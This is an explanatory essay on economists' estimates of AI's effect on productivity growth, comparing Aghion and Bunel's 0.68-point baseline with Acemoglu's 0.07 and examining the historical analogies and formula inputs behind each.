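# Aghion and Bunel's estimates of AI's effect on productivity growth

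## The question and Acemoglu's low estimate

In the short note *AI and Growth* (2024), the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimate how much artificial intelligence will add to productivity growth over ten years. Their baseline estimate is 0.68 percentage points a year. Daron Acemoglu had applied the same formula that spring in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2024) and arrived at about 0.07, so the difference comes entirely from their inputs. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online calculator that lists both sets of inputs, puts the total gain after ten years at 6.8 per cent for Aghion and Bunel and 0.66 per cent for Acemoglu.

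Aghion holds posts at the Collège de France, INSEAD and the London School of Economics. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2025) awarded him and Peter Howitt jointly half of that year's Nobel prize in economics for explaining growth driven by innovation. Bunel was an economist at the Banque de France when the note came out. He joined INSEAD in January 2026 to work with Aghion on how AI affects productivity and employment, according to INSEAD's profile *Simon Bunel*.

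On 13 March 2024 the French Artificial Intelligence Commission, which Aghion and Anne Bouverot chaired, gave its report to the French president (Sorbonne University, *Report proposed by the government's AI commission*, 2024). The report, *AI* (2024), already contained the comparison with electricity and computing from which Aghion and Bunel's note derives a range of 0.8 to 1.3 points a year. Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), circulated his working paper that spring, and Aghion and Bunel answered it with their note in June. The journal *Economic Policy* published Acemoglu's final version online later in 2024 and in print in its 2025 volume, so some works cite it as Acemoglu (2025).

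Goldman Sachs had forecast that AI would raise US productivity growth by 1.5 percentage points a year for a decade, and the McKinsey Global Institute had estimated that AI and other automation could add as much as 1.5 to 3.4 percentage points a year to growth in advanced economies. Acemoglu examined whether evidence about particular jobs could support effects that large, and concluded that it could not.

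### What the percentages measure

These estimates use two measures of productivity. Labour productivity is output per hour worked, and total factor productivity (TFP) is output relative to labour and capital together. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *What's the difference between Labor Productivity and Total Factor Productivity?*, explains the difference with three firms that dig trenches. Alice's ten workers dig a mile a day by hand. Bob's two workers dig the same distance with an excavator, so his labour productivity is five times hers. But if the excavator costs as much as eight workers, Bob and Alice spend the same amount per mile, and their TFP is equal. Carlos has the same number of workers as Bob and the same excavator, but his firm digs a mile and a half a day. His TFP is 50% higher than Bob's, perhaps because he schedules better or has trained his staff.

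For a whole economy, labour productivity growth is roughly TFP growth plus contributions from extra capital per hour worked and a more skilled workforce, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics' handbook, *Office of Productivity and Technology*, explains. A technology that also prompts firms to invest will therefore raise labour productivity by more than it raises TFP. This matters for the note because its historical range refers to labour productivity, while the formula gives TFP.

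An addition to the annual growth rate is also different from the total gain after ten years. Suppose a worker produces goods worth €100,000 a year, in an economy where productivity would grow by 1 per cent a year without AI. After ten years, the worker would produce about €110,460 a year without AI. Adding Acemoglu's 0.07 percentage points to annual growth raises that to €111,230, a gain of about €770. Adding Aghion and Bunel's 0.68 points raises it to €118,130, a gain of about €7,670. (At such low rates compounding hardly matters, so multiplying the annual addition by ten comes close to the ten-year total.) US labour productivity has grown by about 2.1 per cent a year since 1947. An extra 0.68 points would be easy to see in the statistics if it lasted, but an extra 0.07 would be very hard to detect.

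### From one task to the whole economy

Both estimates rest on a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. When a task becomes cheaper, the economy's productivity rises by the percentage cost saving on that task times the task's share of GDP. Suppose bookkeeping makes up 5 per cent of GDP and new software cuts its cost by 10 per cent. This frees resources worth 0.5 per cent of GDP, which the economy can use to make something else, so productivity rises by 0.5 per cent.

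One might expect to need a good deal more information than this. Prices will fall, some bookkeepers will change jobs and firms may order more bookkeeping than before. The theorem allows an economist to ignore all of that, provided that markets are competitive, that doubling all inputs doubles output, and that the change is small. In such an economy firms have already arranged production so that moving one more worker or machine from task to task brings no gain. A small improvement in one task leaves next to nothing to be had from further reshuffling. Acemoglu can then write

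TFP gain = average cost saving × GDP share of the tasks affected

and the equation holds whether AI takes over a task or merely helps a person do it faster.

The proviso about small changes can matter. The US electricity industry and the retailer Walmart have about the same sales relative to GDP, roughly 3 per cent, so under the theorem an equal improvement in either is worth the same. EconomicDynamics' *Research Agenda*, an overview of work by David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi, uses this pair to show that the theorem can fail for large shocks, since the economic loss from losing electricity would far exceed the gain from an equally large improvement in it. When tasks depend on one another and one becomes much cheaper, the others soon become the bottleneck. Acemoglu's numbers are probably small enough for the simple equation to work, but it becomes less reliable as the inputs grow.

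### The four terms

To put numbers in, Acemoglu splits each half of the equation in two. Aghion and Bunel write out the result as a product of four terms:

ten-year TFP gain = exposure × profitable share × labour cost savings × labour share

Exposure is the share of GDP made up of tasks that AI could take over or speed up. Acemoglu bases his estimate on work by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who used the language model GPT-4 to rate more than 19,000 task descriptions from O*NET, a US database of occupations. The ratings estimated what fraction of each task's activities AI could perform, including with software that developers might yet build on current models. Acemoglu drops every task rated at 50 per cent or below, weights occupations by the wages they pay, and finds that 20 per cent of the US wage bill is exposed, which he treats as a share of GDP.

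Using AI for an exposed task isn't always worthwhile, since a system may cost more to build and run than it saves. Acemoglu puts the profitable share, the part of exposed tasks in which using AI will pay within ten years, at 23 per cent. The figure comes from Maja Svanberg and colleagues, who studied only computer vision, or software that interprets images. He applies it to language models and all other AI because he has no other source, and concedes that this "is not an innocuous step". On these figures, AI will affect 0.20 × 0.23, or 4.6 per cent, of GDP.

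Acemoglu bases his estimate of labour cost savings on two experiments. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave white-collar workers short writing tasks such as press releases, and those with access to ChatGPT finished about 40 per cent faster. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied the introduction of an AI assistant at a customer service firm, where staff resolved queries about 14 per cent faster. The average is 27 per cent. Acemoglu excludes a larger effect, 55.8 per cent, which Sida Peng and colleagues found when programmers built a simple web server with the coding tool GitHub Copilot. The task was narrow, and the tool had been trained on that kind of code. All three experiments used systems from 2023 or earlier. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) uses a version of the formula with much larger savings, projected from newer models, and estimates a productivity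 gain of about 20 per cent over ten years.

These savings apply to wages, and wages are only part of the cost of a product. The labour share, the part of value added paid to workers, converts them into savings on total cost. Acemoglu adjusts it for the industries in which exposed tasks are found and gets 0.535, which turns a 27 per cent saving on labour into a 14.4 per cent saving overall. The full calculation is then

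0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 ≈ 0.0066

or 0.66 per cent over ten years.

Sources give slightly different figures for this result. Aghion and Bunel credit Acemoglu with a labour share of 0.57 and a gain of around 0.7 per cent, which are consistent, since using 0.57 as the last factor in the calculation gives 0.71 per cent. The MIT Stone Center lists 0.535 and 0.66. The article in *Economic Policy* agrees with the MIT Stone Center, and the abstract of the National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, already has 0.66 per cent. Aghion and Bunel may have used an earlier draft, or they may have used the labour share before the adjustment for exposure, which the published article gives as 0.576. Acemoglu gives the annual rate as 0.064 per cent, while dividing 0.66 by ten gives 0.066, and the 0.07 in Aghion and Bunel's note comes from the rounded 0.7. These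 differences don't affect the dispute, in which the estimates differ by a factor of ten.

Acemoglu also converts his TFP gain into a GDP gain. If firms expand their capital in step with output, the 0.66 per cent gain in TFP becomes a 1.16 per cent gain in GDP, or 1.56 per cent with a large investment boom. If hours worked don't change, labour productivity rises by the same percentages, so these are the right figures to compare with the note's historical range. They amount to 0.12 to 0.16 points a year, still far below 0.8.

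### Why Acemoglu thinks even this may be too high

The experiments behind the 27 per cent figure covered work that suits AI, and Acemoglu doubts that the results carry over to other work. He calls a task easy to learn if it has a reliable, observable measure of success and a simple link between action and outcome. Boiling an egg and checking the identity of someone locked out of an account are easy in this sense, and so is some programming, even though people can find it hard. Finding the cause of a persistent cough is hard to learn because the possible causes are many and depend on the patient's history, and nobody has a large, clean record of correct diagnoses to train a system on. The system has to learn from what doctors usually do, so it will tend to perform about as well as the average doctor.

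Acemoglu and his research assistant sorted the 4,089 exposed tasks into easy and hard. They classified verbs ("transcribe" is easy, "diagnose" is hard), broader types of activity and a sample of 500 tasks by hand, then trained a statistical model to classify the rest. Weighted by wages, 72.6 per cent of exposed work was easy. Acemoglu keeps the 27 per cent saving for easy tasks and assumes 7 per cent for hard ones, half of what the customer service study found. This lowers the ten-year TFP gain from 0.66 to 0.53 per cent. The lower figure is probably the source of the "roughly 0.05" per cent a year in MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*, a news article about his work.

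Acemoglu's 7 per cent figure for savings on hard tasks is a guess, as he more or less says, because no one had yet measured them. If AI saved nothing on hard tasks, the total would be about 0.48 per cent, and if it saved as much as on easy ones, the total would return to 0.66. The distinction therefore changes the estimate by less than a fifth of a percentage point over a decade, which is too little to explain the gap between the estimate and 6.8 per cent.

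He gives two further reasons for caution that he does not include in the calculation. The first is slow adoption. Fewer than 1.5 per cent of US businesses had invested in AI in 2019, and much of the exposed work takes place in small and medium-sized firms. That survey predates ChatGPT by three years, so it is weak evidence about how quickly firms take up language models. The second is the cost of reorganising work around a new technology, which can hold back measured gains for a long time. He cites research on digital technologies in which the early period without measured gains lasts at least twenty years. The second reason seems stronger, since the experiments measured how fast individuals worked and not what their firms earned from it.

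Acemoglu also warns that some new AI products may add to GDP while leaving people worse off, as with manipulative advertising or the race between cyberattackers and defenders. He cites an experiment in which college students valued their own access to TikTok and Instagram at an average of $53 a month but would have paid $19 a month to have everyone they knew, themselves included, off the platforms. On that basis he estimates, very speculatively, that such activities could raise GDP by 2 per cent while lowering welfare by the equivalent of 0.72 per cent of consumption.

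Acemoglu calls 0.66 per cent an upper bound, and it may be one for the effects his formula covers, which are AI taking over tasks and AI helping people with them. The estimate is lower because the formula leaves out two other effects. It omits useful new kinds of work because he sees the industry putting its effort elsewhere, though he thinks such work could raise productivity by more than cost savings do. It also omits faster scientific discovery because he did not expect large effects from that within ten years.

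Acemoglu kept the formula and varied its inputs to see how much the result would change. Including the programmers' experiment raises the average labour saving to 36 per cent and the ten-year gain to 0.89 per cent. Assuming that the cost of computer vision falls by 10 per cent a year raises the profitable share from 23 to 30 per cent, and the gain again to about 0.9 per cent. He considered that fall in costs an aggressive assumption, and concluded that only a larger share of affected tasks could make a sizeable difference.

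## Evidence from electricity and computing: the French AI Commission's estimate

Acemoglu built his estimate up from savings on individual tasks. Before him, the French Artificial Intelligence Commission had measured how much faster productivity grew during two earlier waves of technology, electricity and computing, and assumed that AI would speed up growth by about as much.

The French government set up the Commission in September 2023. Six months later, the Commission made 25 recommendations and asked for €5 billion of public money a year for five years, or about 0.3 per cent of public spending. The growth estimate was part of its case for that money. Bunel was one of the Commission's fifteen rapporteurs, and he and Aghion repeat much of its chapter on growth in their note.

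### Where 0.8 and 1.3 come from

The data come from *Productivity Trends in Advanced Countries between 1890 and 2012*, in which Bergeaud, Cette and Lecat, three economists at the Banque de France, compare output per hour in 13 countries. The Commission publishes only its own results, but Aghion and Bunel also give the growth rates behind them. The table shows average labour productivity growth in per cent a year.

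| Wave | Before | During | After | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, Europe | 1.8 (1899–1913) | 3.1 (1921–1932) | 1.4 (1933–1938) | +1.3 points |
| Computing, United States | 1.4 (1984–1995) | 2.2 (1996–2007) | 1.0 (2008–2017) | +0.8 points |

The acceleration is the middle rate minus the first. The rates in the "after" column show that the faster growth ended and aren't used in the calculation. Aghion and Bunel leave out 1914 to 1920 to avoid the effects of the First World War and postwar reconstruction.

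In public, Aghion has tended to use a figure between the two. At a French parliamentary hearing, he said he expected about 1 per cent a year of extra growth for ten years (OPECST, *Audition de Philippe Aghion et Anne Bouverot*, 2024). In a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, he called the same figure a "conservative average" of the two revolutions (Aghion, *The Growth and Employment Effects of AI*, 2024).

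### Why factories waited for their gains

Before electricity, a factory's water wheel or steam engine turned a long central shaft, which drove all the machines. Similar machines had to stand side by side along the shaft, regardless of the order of the work. Adding electric motors to this arrangement brought only part of the possible gain. From the 1910s, wiring and small motors gave each machine its own power. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, which led to the assembly line.

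*Productivity trends from 1890 to 2012 in advanced countries* (Bergeaud, Cette and Lecat, 2014) summarises several reasons the economic historian Paul David gave for the delay. It didn't pay to scrap a steam engine that still worked. The full benefit required new buildings as well as new motors, and architects and engineers had to learn to design them through practice.

The Commission and the note both expect a similar delay for AI and conclude that it is nearly over, but they count the years differently. Aghion and Bunel put electricity's lag at about thirty years. They count AI's lag from the 1990s, so it would end roughly now. That was when more people began to use machine learning, in which a computer finds patterns in data instead of following hand-written rules. The Commission puts electricity's lag at some twenty years and says AI innovations have been spreading for only about ten.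 It expects a shorter wait than for electricity because generative AI is much easier to deploy and suits service jobs. It gives the example of video game studios, which now produce the outline of a game in two months instead of six. In his San Francisco talk, Aghion used a third count, in which nothing happens for about ten years after the first big discovery. He dated the invention of "AI and machine learning" to a little over ten years before the talk.

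Lags of ten, twenty and thirty years thus all lead to the same starting date, so the parallel does little to establish that date. One could also count from the first practical dynamo, which Bergeaud and colleagues date to 1867. American industry converted to electricity in earnest only after 1914–1917, nearly fifty years later. A similar lag from the 1990s would put AI's gains in the 2040s.

The Commission's argument is better than the note's because it includes a reason for AI to differ from electricity. People can use a chatbot without rebuilding their offices, and ChatGPT reached a million users in five days, while Instagram took two and a half months. But how quickly people try a website is a poor guide to how soon firms will change the way they work, and much of the delay David described came from reorganising production. The Commission itself expects AI to require new ways of working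 and additional investment.

### What the boost would mean for France

The Commission takes 1.35 per cent a year as France's medium-term growth rate without AI. Adding 0.8 or 1.3 points gives 2.15 or 2.65 per cent. After ten years at those rates, GDP in 2034 would be €250 billion to €420 billion higher than without AI, a gain the Commission compares with the value added of the whole of French industry. These figures imply a starting GDP of about €2.7 trillion and a 2034 GDP 8 to 14 per cent higher than it would be without AI. Later in the chapter the Commission gives the gain as €500 billion, which matches neither end of the range and may be left over from a draft. The calculation assumes that employment doesn't change, so all the extra productivity becomes extra output.

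The Commission writes in its summary that French growth "could double". Adding the 1.3 points from electricity would raise growth from 1.35 to 2.65 per cent, an increase of 96 per cent. Adding the 0.8 points from computing would raise it by only 59 per cent, so the claim fits only the top of the range. Productivity growth, which the Commission puts at 0.5 per cent a year without AI, would more than double in either case.

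The faster growth is temporary because it comes from adoption. While firms are adopting AI, more of the economy reaches a higher level of productivity each year. Once they have all adopted it and reorganised, output remains higher than it would have been without AI, but grows at its old rate. In his talk, Aghion put that point at about 2035. Growth would stay higher permanently only if AI also made it easier to produce new ideas, an effect the Commission describes but doesn't try to measure.

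### How this differs from Acemoglu's method

Acemoglu's formula counts only cost savings on existing tasks. A past acceleration in productivity growth also includes the effects of other changes at the time, such as new products, rearranged factories, investment in equipment, and efficient firms taking business from inefficient ones. The Commission applies the full past acceleration to AI, which assumes that AI will spread through the entire economy and that firms will reorganise around it as thoroughly as they did around electric motors. It doesn't estimate either effect separately. Acemoglu's inputs can be checked one at a time, but his formula would leave out most of what made electricity important.

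The Commission used task data only to study jobs. Drawing on an International Labour Organization study of occupations, it concludes that AI could directly replace about 5 per cent of jobs in a country like France. It warns that such studies are static, since they ignore the tasks that AI will create. It also calls them an upper bound, because they assume that automating every suitable task is profitable, which it considers far from true today. Acemoglu's profitable share is meant to correct for this assumption. The Commission didn't combine exposure with cost savings to estimate growth. Aghion and Bunel added that calculation in June.

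The growth accounting in Bergeaud and colleagues allows a rough conversion of the historical figures from labour productivity to TFP, so that they can be set beside Acemoglu's:

labour productivity growth = TFP growth + 0.3 × growth in capital per hour worked

The 0.3 is roughly capital's share of national income. If firms expand their capital in step with output and hours don't change, capital per hour grows at the same rate as labour productivity, and TFP accounts for the remaining 70 per cent of labour productivity growth. The historical range of 0.8 to 1.3 points then becomes 0.56 to 0.91 points of TFP. Acemoglu's conversion from TFP to GDP implies a larger capital share, which would give 0.46 to 0.74. The note's baseline of 0.68 falls inside both ranges, so its two methods still give consistent results when both are measured in TFP. Acemoglu's 0.07 is about a seventh of the lowest figure,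 0.46.

### Was electricity behind Europe's fast growth?

The comparison depends on how closely each acceleration is linked to its technology, and for electricity in Europe that link is weak. Bergeaud and colleagues, who compiled the data, find that the inventions of the late nineteenth century produced one big wave of productivity growth, which reached the United States between the wars and Europe only after the Second World War. They attribute Europe's fast growth in the 1920s largely to reconstruction and catching up.

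The pattern across countries suggests that some of the growth was recovery from the First World War rather than an effect of electricity. Between the end of the war and the Depression, labour productivity grew by around 5 per cent a year in the countries that now form the core of the euro area, and by around 6 per cent in France and Germany, which the war had hit hardest. Britain's trend barely changed. Bergeaud and colleagues attribute this to Britain's barriers to competition, which may have limited the gains from electricity there, but it is hard to see why electricity would have raised growth most in the countries with the most war damage. Leaving out 1914 to 1920 removes the war and the first two years of peace, but the recovery lasted longer.

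The growth accounting supports the same conclusion. TFP in these countries also grew by around 5 per cent a year, so extra capital per hour contributed very little. Electrifying an economy takes a lot of new equipment, so some of the gain would probably show up as capital. Growth with hardly any more capital per hour looks more like people returning to normal work in industries disrupted by the war. This is suggestive at best, because estimates of the capital stock in the 1920s are rough.

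The 1.4 per cent figure for 1933 to 1938 is also poor evidence that a technology's boost fades after about a decade, because Europe was failing to recover from the Depression. In the United States, labour productivity grew by around 5 per cent a year after 1933, helped by a cyclical rebound and also by new products, private research and better roads.

Even with the right dates, electricity would explain only part of the 1.3 points. Following the economist Robert Gordon, Bergeaud and colleagues also list the internal combustion engine, chemicals, and communications such as the telephone and radio, and they add new methods of management and finance. If electricity accounted for half of the 1.3 points, the comparison would yield 0.65 points for AI. One could fairly attribute the assembly line to electricity, since it depended on electric motors, and argue that AI too will prompt other inventions,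 but the same reasoning doesn't apply to the car engine.

### Computing, and the choice of years and countries

The evidence for the link is much stronger for computing. Aghion noted in his talk that the American surge of 1995 to 2005, and the decline that followed, took place mostly in industries that produced information technology or used it heavily. The Commission reports that these industries also account for almost all of the gap between French and American growth from 1997 to 2006.

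The choice of years matters more here. The 0.8-point gain comes from computing's best twelve years, which the economists could identify in hindsight. From 1996 to 2017, using the rates in the table, American labour productivity grew by an average of about 1.65 per cent a year, only a quarter of a point faster than in 1984–1995. The same exercise for Europe from 1921 to 1938 reduces 1.3 points to about 0.7. The forecast for AI covers the ten years from 2024, and nobody knows whether those will be its best. The calculation also errs in the other direction, because computers were already raising American productivity in the 1980s, so the "before" period contains some of the effect it is meant to isolate.

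For a forecast about France, the choice of country is a bigger problem. The Commission takes its evidence on electricity from Europe and its evidence on computing from the United States. In a short summary of their work under the same title, Bergeaud, Cette and Lecat (2015) conclude that the computing wave also benefited Britain, but apparently no other European country and not Japan. They cite research that attributes the lag to less education and stricter regulation of labour and product markets. If the Commission had used France's experience of computing, it would have found little or no acceleration to apply to AI.

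Gilbert Cette, one of the three, has since made this objection directly to the Commission's estimate. Cette and Chaney (2024), in *Intelligence artificielle*, accept that the gains from electricity were large, but describe those from computing as weak or even negligible in the great majority of advanced countries, despite their heavy use of computers. They allow that the gains from computing may be late, as those from electricity were. They also don't rule out Gordon's view that the fast growth of the twentieth century was the exception and slow growth is normal. They expect AI's effect to be positive but consider its size highly uncertain.

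The Commission knew that France had gained little from digital technology. It reports that wealth per head rose by 14 per cent in France between 2001 and 2022, against 29 per cent in the United States, and uses the contrast to argue for its spending plan. The 0.8 points are best read as what France could gain if it adopted AI as successfully as Americans adopted computers. That is a reasonable target for a government, but anyone who uses it as a forecast has to assume that the policy will work.

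The estimate also rests on only two cases, both chosen because growth sped up. A technology that raised similar hopes but never affected the national figures would not have been included. Aghion names the steam engine as an earlier revolution of the same kind, but the data begin in 1890, too late to show its effect.

The best defence of extrapolating from earlier technologies is that the alternatives were no better. Aghion told his San Francisco audience that most of the research on getting from single firms to the whole economy was still to be done, and that extrapolation was "the best we can do now". The wrong dates for electricity don't necessarily make the 1.3-point estimate too high. American labour productivity growth rose from around 1.5 per cent a year before the First World War to around 5 per cent after 1933, and the acceleration in continental Europe after 1945 was even stronger.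 Both accelerations also include recovery from a disaster, and the European one includes catching up with the United States, so neither isolates the effect of electricity. David also argued that statistics understate such gains because they measure new and better products poorly. The 0.8-point estimate has better evidence than the 1.3-point one, but only for a country that adopts AI as the United States adopted computing.

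## Evidence from tasks: the same formula with different inputs

The historical comparison estimates AI's total effect on productivity growth but doesn't show how AI would produce it. For their second estimate, Aghion and Bunel use Acemoglu's formula with inputs from their own reading of the research. They set a range and a baseline for three of its four terms and keep Acemoglu's value for the fourth, the labour share.

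| Input | Acemoglu | Note's range | Note's baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.20 | 0.185–0.68 | 0.60 |
| Profitable share | 0.23 | 0.23–0.80 | 0.50 |
| Labour cost savings | 0.27 | 0.27–0.40 | 0.40 |
| Labour share | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| TFP gain, points a year | 0.07 | 0.07–1.24 | 0.68 |

The bottom of the range takes the lowest value of every input: 0.185 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 comes to about 0.65 per cent over ten years, which is more or less Acemoglu's estimate. The highest values together give 12.4 per cent. The baseline is

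0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 ≈ 0.068

or 6.8 per cent over ten years.

Neither Acemoglu nor Aghion and Bunel break down the gap between 0.07 and 0.68, but the breakdown can be calculated from their inputs. Replacing only Acemoglu's exposure with the note's baseline raises his result from 0.07 to 0.21. Replacing only the profitable share raises it to 0.15, and replacing only the savings raises it to 0.10. The terms multiply, so the note's result is almost 10 times Acemoglu's, with exposure 3 times as large, the profitable share 2.2 times and the savings 1.5 times. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplied factors add up, exposure accounts for about half of the gap, the profitable share for a third and savings for a sixth.

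### Exposure: 60 per cent of what?

Aghion and Bunel found two low figures for exposure to AI and two much higher ones. Paweł Gmyrek and colleagues at the International Labour Organization (ILO) rated tasks one by one in 2023 and found 18.5 per cent exposed in advanced countries. Acemoglu derived the other low figure, 19.9 per cent, from the ratings of Eloundou and colleagues, though Aghion and Bunel credit it directly to Eloundou and colleagues. The high figures, 60 per cent for the United States and 68 per cent for Britain, come from an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper. Aghion and Bunel describe these as shares of tasks and assume that the shares of GDP would be similar.

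In fact they are shares of workers. Pizzinelli, Panton and colleagues (2023), in *Labor Market Exposure to AI*, start from an existing index that links ten uses of AI, such as image recognition and text creation, to 52 human abilities, such as oral comprehension. An occupation scores highly if it relies on the abilities closest to what AI does. Pizzinelli and colleagues call an occupation highly exposed if its score is above the median, and count the people who work in such occupations. In the United States, 68 per cent of female workers and 51 per cent of male workers do, which averages about 60 per cent. An IMF slide presentation (2024) also describes the figure as the share of workers in advanced economies who are in "high-exposure occupations".

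This makes the 60 per cent unsuitable for the formula. That figure counts all the hours of people in highly exposed occupations, such as lawyers, including the hours spent on work that AI can't help with. Because the cut-off is the median exposure across occupations, the figure also wouldn't change if AI became twice as useful in every occupation. It is above 50 per cent in the United States because many Americans have professional, managerial or office jobs, and it is only 26 per cent in India, where far more people farm. Pizzinelli and colleagues warn that the index is "not apt to provide a headline figure" for how many workers are exposed in absolute terms.

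Weighting workers by pay instead of counting them equally would raise the figure, since well-paid workers are more likely to be in exposed occupations. But that correction is probably small compared with the error from counting whole jobs as exposed.

Aghion and Bunel could have made a better case for high exposure from a source they already cite. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) estimated that workers could do about 15 per cent of US tasks much faster with a language model alone, and between 47 and 56 per cent with additional software built on top of it. These shares of tasks are estimates of potential, based on what AI can do, and most of the higher figure depended on software that developers had not yet built.

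More recent estimates lie between Acemoglu's 20 per cent and the note's 60. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (September 2025) puts exposure at 40 per cent of US labour income. Like Acemoglu, it excludes tasks if AI could do less than half of their components, so its estimate is the closest match to the input the formula requires. Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler (2026), in *Disruption without Dividend?*, find that about 32 per cent of employment in high-income countries is exposed, using a new ILO index based on nearly 30,000 task descriptions and a survey of 1,640 workers. The ILO's earlier figure was 18.5 per cent, but it used a different method, and both figures count jobs. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) says there is no perfect way to identify the tasks AI will affect. Still, 40 per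 cent has better support than either 20 or 60. With the note's other inputs unchanged, it would lower the result from 0.68 to 0.46.

### Which tasks are worth automating

The note's argument about the profitable share is stronger. Acemoglu's 23 per cent comes from *Beyond AI Exposure*, in which Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) examined when a firm would save money by using a computer vision system for work that people do by eye, such as checking products for defects. According to Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, such systems could technically do 80 per cent of vision tasks, but would pay for themselves in only 23 per cent, measured by the wages involved. The main obstacle is the "last mile", the cost of adapting a general system to one firm's work.

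Aghion and Bunel point out that the 23 per cent figure applies only to a single moment. Keeping it fixed for ten years assumes that AI will get no cheaper, which is very hard to believe. Aghion and Bunel take their higher figures from Svanberg and colleagues' scenarios, in which costs fall by 10, 20 or 50 per cent a year. Aghion and Bunel's baseline uses research by Tamay Besiroglu and Marius Hobbhahn, who found that the price of a given amount of computing power had been falling by 22 per cent a year. At that rate, the same computing power would cost about 8 per cent of its original price after ten years, and AI would be worth using in about half of the exposed tasks.

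The top of the range, 80 per cent, requires costs to halve every year, falling to a thousandth of their original level after ten years. Aghion and Bunel base this scenario on the finding that the computing power of language models had doubled every nine or ten months. But more computing power in a model doesn't mean cheaper computing, as they partly acknowledge when they mention energy costs and diminishing returns. At 80 per cent, firms would also find it profitable to automate about as many vision tasks as Brookings considers technically possible.

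Even a 22 per cent annual decline may be too fast for computer vision. That figure measures the price of processors, while the last mile consists largely of engineers' time and data collection, which don't get cheaper just because processors do. If these made up half of a system's cost and stayed the same, the total would fall by less than half in ten years, however cheap computing became. Acemoglu's test with a 10 per cent annual decline, which gave a profitable share of 30 per cent, may therefore be closer to the truth for vision systems.

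For language models, however, the starting point of 23 per cent is probably too low. A factory inspecting its own product needs its own system, but the provider of a chatbot can spread the cost of development over millions of customers. The National Academies observe that many users experience generative AI as another app or website, or a new feature in software they already have. The tasks that computer vision systems could do also account for only 1.6 per cent of US pay, according to The Decoder's *Visual AI may change the job market slower than expected*.

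Direct evidence on how many language tasks are profitable is scarce, but there is now plenty on how widely AI is used. Alex Imas's review of research up to March 2026, *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, describes a survey of nearly 750 corporate executives in which more than half of the firms had already invested in AI. It also covers a study by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations. Where employers provided both a chatbot and training, 93 per cent of workers had used AI in their jobs and 28 per cent used it daily.

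People can use a tool that isn't profitable, and they aren't always good judges of whether it is. The research group METR had 16 experienced programmers complete 246 tasks, with AI allowed on a random selection. AI made them 19 per cent slower, but afterwards they believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster. Even so, the rapid spread of AI makes 50 per cent by 2034 easier to defend than 23 per cent.

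### How 27 per cent became 40

Acemoglu averaged 40 per cent for writing and 14 per cent for customer service, which gives 27 per cent. Aghion and Bunel average 55.8 per cent for programming, 40 per cent for writing and 25 per cent for customer service, which gives about 40 per cent. Adding the programming experiment, which Acemoglu had left out, accounts for about ten of the thirteen extra points, and the higher customer service figure accounts for the rest.

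The change to customer service is reasonable, because a ten-year forecast depends on how much time people save once they have learned to use the tool. The note gives 14 per cent as the effect in the first month after staff received the AI assistant, and about 25 per cent as the level at which it settled some months later. (In Imas's summary of the published study, 14 to 15 per cent is the average effect for all staff, not the first-month effect.) A smaller problem is that the three numbers don't all measure the same thing. The writers and programmers took 40 and 55.8 per cent less time, while the customer service staff resolved 25 per cent more queries per hour, which means 20 per cent less time per query. Correcting this lowers the average only from 40 to 39 per cent.

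The programming figure is harder to justify, because larger trials have since found smaller effects. Imas reports that Kevin Zheyuan Cui and colleagues studied nearly 5,000 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Those with an AI assistant completed 26 per cent more pull requests (finished pieces of code submitted for review). An internal Google study found that developers took 21 per cent less time per task. Replacing 55.8 with 26 lowers the note's average from 40 to about 30 per cent.

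The savings should also come from the same kind of work as the exposure figure, but in the note they don't. They come from people writing press releases and customer service staff, whose tasks suit AI well. The baseline applies these savings to 60 per cent of the economy multiplied by 50 per cent, or 30 per cent of GDP, including much of what managers and professionals do. Experiments on such work have had mixed results. Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave small-business owners in Kenya an assistant built on GPT-4 and found no average effect on revenue or profit over five months. The stronger businesses did about 15 per cent better and the weaker ones 8 to 10 per cent worse. Management consultants using GPT-4 worked 25 per cent faster on tasks within its abilities, but did worse than colleagues without AI on a task outside its abilities.

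As a rough calculation, suppose the 40 per cent saving holds for the 20 per cent of the economy that Acemoglu counts as exposed, while another 40 per cent of the economy gets only the 7 per cent saving he assumes for hard tasks. The average saving is then 18 per cent, and the note's estimate falls from 0.68 to 0.31. For some skilled work, though, 7 per cent is much too low. In a Swedish trial with 105,934 women, radiologists who used AI to screen for breast cancer needed 44 per cent fewer readings of the images and detected 29 per cent more cancers.

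All of these experiments used systems that are now out of date. Imas notes that coding agents, which carry out long programming jobs with little supervision, arrived too recently to affect the studies he reviews. This is a problem for both estimates. Aghion and Bunel rightly object to holding the profitable share fixed for ten years, but they hold savings fixed at the level of systems from 2023 or earlier. If AI keeps improving, later systems will save more time on the same tasks and help with tasks that earlier ones couldn't do. The trials therefore suggest that 40 per cent was too high for the tools of 2023, but they are much weaker evidence of what firms will save in 2034.

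The choice of labour share has little effect on the estimate by comparison. Aghion and Bunel keep 0.57 because they know of no study that adjusts the figure for exposure more precisely or covers other countries. Using Acemoglu's published share of 0.535 would give an estimate of 0.64 instead of 0.68, and an unadjusted share of 0.60 would give 0.72.

### Is 0.68 a median?

In their abstract, Aghion and Bunel call 0.68 a "median estimate", but they got it by picking one value for each input and multiplying. They didn't calculate a median, so the figure doesn't show that half of the plausible results are higher and half are lower. It looks central because it happens to be near the midpoint between 0.07 and 1.24, about 0.65.

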